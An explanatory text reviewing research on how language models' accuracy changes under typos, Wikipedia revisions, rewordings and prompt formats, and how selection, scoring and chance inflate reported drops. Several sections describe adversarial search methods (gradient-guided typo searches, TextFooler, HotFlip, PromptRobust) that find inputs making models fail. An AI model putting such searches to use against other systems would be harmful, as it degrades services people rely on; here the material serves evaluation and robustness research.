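People also change texts deliberately, usually to improve them. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used such edits in reading tests, where a model answers questions about a passage. The passages in many of these tests come from Wikipedia, which keeps earlier versions of its articles. Wu and colleagues replaced passages with later revisions and kept the questions the same. They used a revised passage only if, for at least one question, all the listed answers still appeared in it.

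The edits made little difference to 16 encoder models (BERT and its relatives). On two versions of SQuAD, a widely used reading test, no model lost more than 1.52% of its overall score. The largest loss on answerable questions was 3.06%. Some models did slightly better on questions that the passage doesn't answer.

To find out why some edits caused failures, Wu and colleagues compared cases where at least one model went from right to wrong with cases where every model stayed right. Annotators classified the edits by purpose, such as copy-editing, adding detail or vandalism. The mix of purposes was similar in both groups, and larger edits were not more likely to cause failures. The edit's location mattered more. Among answerable questions, the edit changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the failures but in 28.5% of the other cases.

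People could still find the correct answer in 86% of the edited passages that had caused failures. About one in seven of these failures may therefore be due to a bad edit rather than a weakness in the model.

Wu and colleagues report larger losses for language models that write out their answers. GPT-4o lost 7.8% and 6.2% of its score on two sets of edited SQuAD passages, and some smaller models lost much more. But they selected these questions because the edits made encoder models fail, so the figures don't estimate the effect of a typical edit.

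Wu and colleagues also gave 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters seven other reading tests, this time without selecting examples that models had failed. The average loss ranged from 3.9% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, to 22.2% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. Edits may make arithmetic harder for these models, but the DROP figure could also include questions whose correct answer had changed. If an editor corrects the score of a football match, the winning margin changes too, and the old answer may still appear elsewhere in the passage. The human check covered only SQuAD. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the models may also have seen the original passages and answers during training. In that case, part of the loss comes from the models no longer being able to rely on memorized answers.

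### How much depends on the wording of a question?

Most benchmarks present each question in one fixed wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models differently worded versions of six multiple-choice tests. They wanted to separate questions that are hard for a model in any wording from questions that it gets right only in some wordings.

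Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right. The total variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first part is the variance of p between questions. The second is the variance between wordings of the same question, averaged over questions. Here is a made-up example with four questions in four wordings each:

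| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks added | Paraphrase | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The model gets 9 of 16 answers right, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or about 0.246. The average of the last column, 0.109, is the variance that comes from wording, and the remaining 0.137 comes from differences between questions. Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness as wording's share of the total variance, which here is 0.109/0.246, or 44%. They found a share of about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

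Brittleness describes how a model's errors are distributed, not how many it makes, so a brittleness of 50% does not mean that half of the answers change. The two models compared earlier both have an average-case error of 1%, but the one that fails on every version of a few texts has a brittleness of zero, while the one that fails on a few versions of every text has a brittleness of 100%.

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so any random differences between runs also count as brittleness. A model that guessed at random would get a high brittleness score even if it ignored the wording. They therefore treat the wording's share as an upper limit. That share also depends on which changes they included, because harsher changes would raise it for every model.

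#### Drops in accuracy

The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing function words and stray spaces. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to both ends of the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The fourth group consists of paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points scores fell under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

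| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
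| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Choosing the most harmful change overstates the typical drop. The 6.49-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from inserting runs of up to ten spaces at random places in the text, while typos caused a drop of only 4.28 points. The average drop across all six word-level changes is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The typos were also much more frequent than in ordinary writing, because by default the program gave every word a 50% chance of getting one.

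These figures are still not worst-case errors, because the most harmful change is chosen once for the whole test, not separately for each question. In the made-up example, each of the three changes lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. But the model gets only question 1 right in every wording, so its worst-case error is 75%.

Paraphrasing lowered scores by less than 1.2 points for seven of the eight models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier to understand because they make the language more uniform. If the second explanation is right, the result is less informative about rewording by real users. According to Romanou and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues reported that instructions reworded by people consistently lowered performance.

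GPT-5 is the exception, but its drop of 5.66 points is uncertain. The 95% interval, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tests, runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the figure may not apply when the model reasons longer.

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether 2,400 questions still had the same answers after gaining typos, losing function words, or having words split or merged. It found only five that had lost essential information, and human experts agreed with it on 94% of the questions both judged. This check did not cover programming tasks, which were more fragile. Word-level changes reduced Qwen 3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied broken names such as "numbe r" into their code, which then failed to run.

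A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it counts any change in the order, even a swap between two models with almost equal scores. Swapping two neighbours among six models leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Typos gave an average correlation of 0.82, equivalent to about three such swaps. Padding with line breaks disturbed the order most, with a correlation of 0.63.

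#### Reasoning and newer models

A model that reasons before answering may notice and correct a misspelling. Word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.38 points when it worked through the questions step by step, slightly less than the 2.79 points when it did not. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite for GPT-5.4. On clean text, the model's standard and "Thinking" modes were about equally accurate, at roughly 91%. Keyboard errors lowered the Thinking mode's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any leading model tested. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but its sample of 100 questions is small, and the two experiments used different models and noise. All these models were released before mid-2026, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

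### Wrong answers or rigid scoring?

A model can also lose points because the scoring program doesn't recognise a correct answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research. They had GPT-4o write 12 templates for multiple-choice questions, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer but didn't change the questions' content.

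Hua and colleagues scored the open models on these questions in two ways. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. In the other method, the model answers in its own words and a second language model judges whether the answer is correct.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Guessing among four options would achieve 25%, so with some templates the log-likelihood scores probably did not reflect the model's answers at all.

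The judge isn't essential if the scoring program is flexible enough. On a maths test, a program that recognised different ways of writing the same expression gave almost as stable a ranking of the models as the judge did. Human annotators checked 600 answers from each of six tests, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's.

#### Stable averages, changing answers

The annotators' verdicts also show that wording still affects whether a model answers individual questions correctly. Gemma 2's success depended on the template for 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions they checked and 48% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. On the rest, it was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12.

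These changes can cancel out in the average. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them each new template gives the model an independent 50% chance of being right. The number of correct answers among the 140 has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about six. That is 0.6 points of accuracy on the whole test, close to the half point that Hua and colleagues measured. The standard deviation can therefore be this small even when one question in seven changes from right to wrong or back across templates.

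#### How far the two results conflict

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust than people had believed, whereas Romanou and colleagues see wording as a major source of variation. But their results largely agree on paraphrases, where their experiments are most alike. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions, and average accuracy barely changed for most models in either study. Their measures also differ, because the brittleness score includes changes that cancel out and the standard deviation across templates does not.

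Hua and colleagues did not test typos, so the typo results don't conflict with their findings either. Better scoring can give credit for a correct answer in an unexpected format, but it can't fix a wrong answer caused by a typo.

However, rigid scoring may account for part of the drops that Romanou and colleagues measured. Their scoring program accepted only an option letter inside a particular tag, so it would have marked a correct answer outside the tag as wrong. In their analysis of step-by-step reasoning, they excluded questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. Without such reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.0% on the unchanged questions in that analysis, compared with 78.6% in the main results. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The analysis also pooled all the questions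 instead of giving the six tests equal weight, so the exclusions may explain only part of these differences.

The large drops from padding and GPT-5's loss on paraphrases remain unexplained. Having a judge rescore the same answers would show whether the models chose wrong options or chose the right ones but formatted them incorrectly.

A model judge's scores can still be hard to interpret when tasks are open-ended. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways and another model score the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between versions for instructions with higher average scores, and the fitted line explained 70% of the variance. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it may follow from the scoring scale. Scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary, and a single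 bad answer both lowers the average and increases the spread. Some of the rewrites also added irrelevant background or deliberate ambiguity, so a different answer was not always a mistake.

### Medical questions

Even when a model's average accuracy is stable, a patient who asks a question only once may get a wrong answer because of how they worded it. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, using 200 multiple-choice questions about medicine. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three models trained to judge whether one text follows from another then compared each rewording with the original. A rewording passed if at least two of the three judged that each version followed from the other. After further checks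 by language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer. But on 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the model was right. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of the two question sets, 12% of rewordings changed the answer, and on 26% of questions at least one changed whether the model was right.

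More accurate models were not always more stable. A medical version of Qwen 3 8B had the best accuracy on the harder set, but it also switched between correct and incorrect answers on 37% of questions, the highest share of any model. Rephrasing the question itself was often the most disruptive change. Switching from clinical to everyday language, as patients and doctors do all the time, also changed many answers.

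Alkaeed and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, much like the scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticise. However, the options, their order and the requested format stayed the same, so mismatched labels are unlikely to explain the changes. Compressing the models to save memory contributed to the changes. Without compression, correctness changed on 12% of questions instead of 20% for Llama 3.1 8B on the easier set.

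Messages from patients are less tidy than exam questions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patient messages by adding typos, extra white space, and uncertain or colourful language, and by swapping or removing gender markers. According to MIT News, Gourabathina was surprised that formatting errors such as extra white space meaningfully changed the models' responses.

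Doctors may also react to how a patient writes, sometimes with good reason, since a patient who writes hesitantly may really be unsure about a symptom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares the treatment choices of models and clinicians on cases with the same clinical content. When only the gender cues or the writing style changed, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did.

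## Natural wordings selected because they fail

A reviewer could easily have written "Spotless performance by the actor", but TextFooler selected that sentence because a classifier got it wrong. Researchers make a similar selection when they reword a question ten times and report the worst result, or when they try hundreds of prompt formats and keep the one with the lowest score. Every text in such a test may look natural. Whether it could have arisen naturally and whether someone used a model's errors to select it are separate questions, and the answers often differ:

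| Text | Could it arise naturally? | Did a model's errors decide the selection? |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's accidental typo | Yes | No |
| The worst of ten fluent paraphrases | Yes | Yes, after the model had answered all ten |
| A plausible typo that a search program chose | Yes | Yes, through the model's loss |
| A prompt format that scored lowest among hundreds | Yes | Yes, through a search over formats |
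| A user's message that someone saved because models failed on it | It did | Yes |
| A random string of letters pasted into every prompt | Hardly ever | No |

The four mixed cases are adversarial examples for the model whose errors were used to select them. They could also arise naturally, so ordinary users may run into the same failures. But the error rate on the selected texts doesn't show how often this happens, because a tester who keeps only the failures will get an error rate of 100% however rare they were.

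### The same typos with and without a search

The effect of selection is easiest to see when everything else stays the same. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) allowed four kinds of typing error: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter and adding extra spaces. Their program uses the gradient to find the most influential words in a question, tries a batch of random errors in them, and keeps the error that makes the model most likely to reply that it can't answer. It then repeats the process for the next error.

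Four typos per question, chosen by a search, lowered Mistral-7B's average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 50.1% to 38.2%. Four random typos of the same kinds lowered it to 47.5%. A person could have made any of these typos, but most of the 11.9-point loss comes from the search, so the 2.6-point loss is a better guide to the effect of careless typing.

Gan and colleagues also gave the questions they had altered for Mistral to a larger model, Vicuna-33B. Its accuracy fell by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random slips. The search had not used Vicuna's errors to select the alterations, but it probably found words that affect both models' answers.

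### The worst of eleven wordings

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to whole requests. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small, varied set of user requests. People then checked every paraphrase and revised any that changed the meaning or did not read fluently. Including the original, each request had eleven wordings.

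A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each answer with its own answer to the request and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50 means the two answers were equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues recorded the lowest, highest and average score over the eleven wordings, then averaged each of these over all requests.

Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored highest of the seven models on the original wordings, averaged 29.2 over all wordings, 9.4 on its worst and 54.9 on its best. The other six models scored between 4.2 and 8.7 on their worst wordings. In one example, a smaller Llama model had to decide from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. It answered yes to the original request, which scored 0.99 out of 1, and no to a paraphrase, which scored 0.0005.

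Cao and colleagues concluded that the models did not follow instructions robustly. The example looks like such a failure, but the averages of 9.4 and 54.9 depend heavily on chance variation in the scores and on the number of wordings.

#### What chance does to a worst score

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time at random, whatever the wording. The probability that it gets all of ten wordings right is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. A tester who compares this with the average of 80% might wrongly conclude that the model is extremely sensitive to wording, but asking the question ten times in identical words would give the same 10.7% probability. Scoring the model on its best answer of the ten has the opposite bias, since it will almost certainly get at least one right.

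The bias grows with the number of wordings. The table compares the random model with Llama-2-70B-chat. For each number of wordings, Cao and colleagues averaged Llama-2-70B-chat's worst and best scores over every possible set of that size.

| Number of wordings | Random model right every time | Llama's worst score | Llama's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 21.0 | 37.3 |
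| 5 | 32.8% | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 16.8% | 11.2 | 52.2 |
| 11 | 8.6% | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues argue that the scores level off and that ten paraphrases are enough. But the worst score was still falling by about half a point with each extra wording, so it is only the lowest score among eleven wordings, and users may get lower scores.

The gap between the worst and best scores is also about as large as the general scatter of the scores would produce. For this model, the scores for the same request had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The highest and lowest of eleven draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.2 standard deviations apart, which would be about 50 points here, and the actual gap was 45.5. The gap therefore adds little information beyond the standard deviation, and neither number shows how much of the scatter comes from the wording. Cao and colleagues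 don't describe repeated runs of the same wording or give error bars, so their results don't settle this.

#### Do models share their worst wordings?

Cao and colleagues infer that each model has its own weaknesses, because different models rarely did worst on the same wording of a request. All three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models for 13%. Across all seven models, there was almost no overlap. If certain wordings were simply bad, the overlap should have been larger.

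The observed overlap is only slightly higher than chance would produce. If each model's worst wording were picked at random from eleven, two models would have the same worst wording for 1/11 of requests (9%), and three models would for 1/121 (0.8%).

The full rankings of the wordings are more informative. Cao and colleagues measured agreement among all seven models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.238. Because W is never negative, even random rankings have a positive average, which for seven models is 1/7, or 0.143. A W of 0.238 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.11 between two models. The two Gemma models had a W of 0.548, close to the average of 0.5 for two random rankings, which undercuts the paper's description of them as being in strong agreement.

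A correlation of 0.11 is small, but random variation in separate models' answers should not produce any correlation. So some wordings were probably a little worse across models, perhaps because they were less clear. The remaining variation could come from weaknesses particular to one model or from chance.

Attempts to predict the worst wording leave the same two possibilities open. Cao and colleagues trained a predictor on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal states, but it did little better than guessing at which of two wordings was better. Llama-2-70B-chat was right 58.9% of the time when asked to choose between the wordings on which it had scored highest and lowest. Cao and colleagues present these results as evidence that bad wordings are hard to identify, but prediction would also fail if the low scores were accidents of a single run.

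They also tried a remedy in which the model combined its predictions for all eleven wordings at every step and wrote a single answer. With this method, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.4, compared with its old worst score of 9.4 and old average of 29.2. The average is the fairer comparison, because the worst, average and best scores are the same when there is only one answer per request. By that measure, the improvement was about two points. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 17.3, well below its old average of 24.0.

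### Asking the same question twice

Repeated runs can separate chance from sensitivity to wording. Let p be the probability that a model answers one wording of a question correctly, and p′ the probability for another wording. Two runs of the first wording disagree, with one right and one wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2p′(1 − p′). A run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

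(p − p′)²

For the random model, p and p′ are both 0.8. Its answers disagree 32% of the time whether or not the wording changes, so the difference is zero. If a model always succeeds with one wording and always fails with the other, its answers never disagree when the wording is repeated and always disagree when it changes, so the difference is 1.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3 8B, answered about 400 questions from three tests, each in seven wordings with five random samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers disagreed more often across different wordings than across repeated samples of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6% of repeated samples and 17.2% of answers to different wordings. This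 gap of 10.6 percentage points would arise if the model always got one wording right and the other wrong in about one pair in ten, and wording made no difference to the rest.

So wording affects the results by more than chance, at least for these models. According to the paper, testing one prompt many times therefore overestimates how reliable a model is for people who rephrase.

Repeated runs are needed even when random sampling is turned off. In the same experiment, such runs still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that judged research questions. At the least random setting, repeated runs agreed on one kind of verdict with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rewording the judge's instructions lowered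 kappa to 0.68.

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored progress on an instruction from a series of images. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 over ten calls with identical instructions, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases. But even when each wording gives stable output, a difference between wordings isn't necessarily the model's error. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), two prompts each gave highly stable lists of genes over repeated runs, but the lists differed from one prompt to the other. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been correct.

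A simple summary is the standard deviation across wordings divided by the standard deviation across random runs, which *ReJump* (2025) uses. A ratio near 1 means that rewording changes the result about as much as running the program again. *ReJump* computes each standard deviation from only three values, which is too few for a precise ratio.

Many studies of prompt sensitivity lack such a comparison. The *Brittlebench* scores, for example, come from one run per wording. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) uses nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions, but only one answer per rewording from each model.

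After picking out a worst wording, researchers can check it by running the model on it again. The random model would return to 80% on the wording it happened to get wrong, but a model would keep failing on a wording that really confuses it.

### A search over prompt formats

Cao and colleagues had few enough wordings to test them all. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wanted to cover far more variants in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, so they wrote FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best- and worst-performing ones. It changes only a prompt's layout: the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering style. Its options come from formats people have used, and rules exclude unnatural combinations.

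FormatSpread estimates the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, without testing every format on every question. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracies. To find the highest accuracy, it draws a value from every distribution in each round, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. It soon stops testing poor formats. After using half of its budget, it searches for the lowest accuracy in the same way. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, testing everything would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread came within one percentage point of the true spread with 51,200.

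Across the tasks and open models tested, the median spread over ten random formats was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

Chance affects these scores much less than those reported by Cao and colleagues, because FormatSpread picks the worst format for a whole task rather than for each question. On 1,000 questions, the random model would score about 78% with the worst of ten formats, close to its true accuracy of 80%. With 320 formats, its best and worst scores would differ by about seven points. Chance could therefore explain some of GPT-3.5's median spread, but not a spread of 56 points. GPT-3.5's answers were probably less random than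 this model's, which would make the effect of chance smaller.

Scoring is a bigger worry, because most of the results for open models use log-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues criticise. In one task with four possible answers, removing the colons from "passage:" and "answer:" raised accuracy from 4.3%, far below chance, to 82.6%. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the text the model wrote, formats that differed in the same way ranked in the opposite order, with 61.2% accuracy with colons and 33.2% without. Formats also ranked differently from model to model. A format that was worse than another for one model was also worse for a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

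Sclar and colleagues describe the result as the range of accuracy that a "non-adversarial user" might encounter. That is fair, since a user might choose any of these formats without intending to cause errors, but the lowest-scoring format was found by deliberately searching for low scores.

### Attack programs as stand-ins for users

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, go further and describe the output of attack programs as simulated user errors. They adapted seven attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, to alter the instruction that precedes each question. The attacks look for the permitted change δ that maximises the model's total loss over a set of questions:

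max over δ of Σ L(f(P + δ, x), y)

where P is the instruction, x a question and y its correct answer. Yet Zhu and colleagues write that the purpose is to simulate changes that may occur naturally, and not to attack the models.

Some of the changes look like slips, such as "instructorr" for "instructor", but others don't. TextFooler replaced "answer" with "address" in an instruction to calculate the answer to a problem. Another attack added the string "KjPJJ2a7RB", and a third added "and false is not true". Five people compared samples of altered instructions with the originals, leaving out the attacks that add text, and judged that at least 85% kept the same meaning. They were not asked whether a user would write the altered versions. One that they accepted was "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", which a user is unlikely to write by mistake.

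Even if every change were plausible, choosing changes to maximise the loss would still misrepresent how often each one occurs. In Zhu and colleagues' transfer tests, instructions altered by TextFooler lowered T5-large's performance by 20% when the changes were chosen to harm T5-large, but by only 4% when they were chosen to harm ChatGPT. For UL2, the figures were 14% and 3%. Typical user errors are not chosen to harm any particular model, so their effect on T5-large is probably closer to 4% than to 20%, and may be smaller still.

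Zhu and colleagues also selected instructions before the attacks began, writing ten of each type and attacking only the three that had performed best. Some of those probably ranked highest partly by luck, so even a harmless rewording would tend to score lower. *PromptRobust* is useful for finding changes that can lower performance, but its average drops don't estimate how much users lower performance by accident.

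### Text that people wrote and models failed on

Selection can distort a test even when every text in it comes from a real person. Suppose two models each get 80% of 1,000 user messages right, and their errors are independent. A researcher keeps only the 200 messages the first model got wrong. The first model now scores 0% and the second still scores about 80%, although both were equally accurate on the full set.

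In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a milder form of this in practice. They filtered easy examples out of existing tests, using 18 models in turn to decide what was easy. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which model had done the filtering. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model also scored disproportionately badly.

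The filter kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Selecting examples that a model fails generally carries this risk, because a model that answers correctly will seem to fail wherever the reference answer is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 messages have wrong labels and a model makes 80 real mistakes on the others, its apparent failures can include 20 wrong labels in 100, which raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to 20%.

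Reworded questions have the same problem. In an example from Razavi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 was asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet. The reworded question used "At which geographical location" instead, and the model's answer, "Sudan's confluence", was marked wrong because the expected answer was still Khartoum, even though the question no longer asked for a city. Researchers who look for rewordings that cause failures will also find ones that changed the question.

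### Who meets the worst wording?

Cao and colleagues defend the worst score as a measure of what users can rely on. People can't be expected to master prompt design, and someone with a single question has no labelled examples to compare wordings on. If a service has many users, some of them will use even an uncommon wording. If eleven wordings of a request are equally common and 1,100 people make it, about 100 of them will use the worst one.

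In medicine, one such failure could be serious. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) argues that clinicians cannot trust a model that changes its diagnosis when someone rewords the question. The rewordings in that study were selected for their similarity to the original question, not for causing errors, so the argument doesn't depend on a search for the worst case.

However, no single user meets the worst wording every time. Someone who makes 20 different requests, each in one of eleven equally likely wordings, has about an 85% chance of using the worst wording at least once, but the chance of using it for all 20 is effectively zero (1 in 11²⁰). This user's scores with Llama-2-70B-chat would average about 29, whereas 9.4 is the score for someone who uses the worst wording in every request.

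This calculation assumes that a person's wording of one request is unrelated to their wording of the next. However, someone who writes in a second language or always types in a hurry may repeatedly use wordings that a model handles badly. Neither the average over all wordings nor the worst wording of each request would reveal this. A tester would have to follow the same people over many requests and compare the model's average performance for each person.

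The objection is also weaker for prompt formats. A developer usually chooses one format and uses it for every user's question, so an unlucky choice can lower the score on the whole task. But developers can test several formats before release, which a patient with one question cannot do.

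## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to the other

Developers can make a model more robust by training it on altered inputs. They may hope that training on typos also makes the model harder to attack, or that training on attacks also helps it handle typos. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, includes a diagram linking lower sensitivity to rewording with lower vulnerability to attacks, but the diagram is conceptual and not based on measurements.

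In principle, there is more reason to expect protection against attacks to help with typos than to expect the reverse. A low worst-case error limits the harm from ordinary typos in the perturbation set, but a model with a low average-case error can still have rare failures that an attacker can find. In practice, training against attacks often leaves the worst-case error high, as it did when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on HotFlip's output, and a high worst-case error guarantees very little about typos.

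### Displacement and direction

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a simple account of why rewording changes a model's output. A language model turns a prompt into hidden states, lists of numbers that each layer computes from those of the layer before. Suppose that a rewording moves the hidden state by Δh, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to that state. To a first approximation, the log-probability changes by

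g · Δh = ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the displacement. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the change cannot be larger than ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖.

The formula suggests how attacks differ from typos, although Liu and Chu do not discuss attackers. HotFlip uses the same kind of estimate to find swaps that point against the gradient, so even a small displacement does a lot of harm. A typo may move the hidden state much further, but in a direction that was not chosen to do harm.

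Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the gradient of the log-probability is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. An attacker who can move the state a distance of 1 in any direction can lower the log-probability by 0.5. A typo that moves the state by (−2, 0) lowers it by 0.6. If training on typos shrinks the first entry of the gradient to 0.03, the same typo lowers the log-probability by only 0.06, but the attacker can still lower it by 0.4. Training against an attack that moves the state only along the second dimension might instead shrink the second entry to 0.04. That attack would then do little damage, but the typo would do as much as before. By this account, robustness carries over when training shrinks the gradient in directions that both kinds of change use, or when it shortens the displacements that both cause.

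Liu and Chu measured how far changes to the input moved the hidden states of 11 models with up to four billion parameters. Typos usually moved them furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Liu and Chu also copied the hidden state for one wording into the model while it was processing another. For Qwen1.5 4B on science questions, the average gap in log-probability between wordings was 2.49. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. Part of this reduction is inevitable, because copying the final state would make the two outputs identical. The experiment supports the claim that displacement matters, but it does not test how much worse a displacement is when its direction is deliberately chosen.

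Jacobian regularization, a remedy that follows directly from the formula, penalizes steep gradients during training. This should help against any change small enough for the approximation to hold. Maloyan describes such penalties as requiring less computation than training on attacks but sometimes being less effective against targeted attacks.

### Training small models on noise and edits

The clearest successes come from training on one kind of accidental change and testing on another. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained translation systems on text in which 40% of the words had a letter randomly deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped, with each type of error equally common. They then tested the systems on transcripts with real misspellings. The misspellings came from Wikipedia edits for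 German and French and from corrected essays for Czech. The table gives translation scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Source language | Share of words misspelled | Ordinary training | Training with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.5 | 34.1 |
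| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest error rates, training on random errors recovered about half of the lost quality for German, 28% for French and 21% for Czech. Quality on clean text fell by at most 0.7 points, and the French system improved slightly. Few people misspell a quarter of their words, however, and when only 2% to 3% of words contained errors, the training improved the German system by 0.2 points and the French system by 1.2, and did not improve the Czech system.

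Belinkov and Bisk had found that training on synthetic errors did not help with natural ones. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their different result to deletions and insertions, which the earlier training did not include. For German, leaving deletions out of training lowered the score on heavily misspelled text from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they shift the other letters of a word, and the system has to learn to recognise the word anyway.

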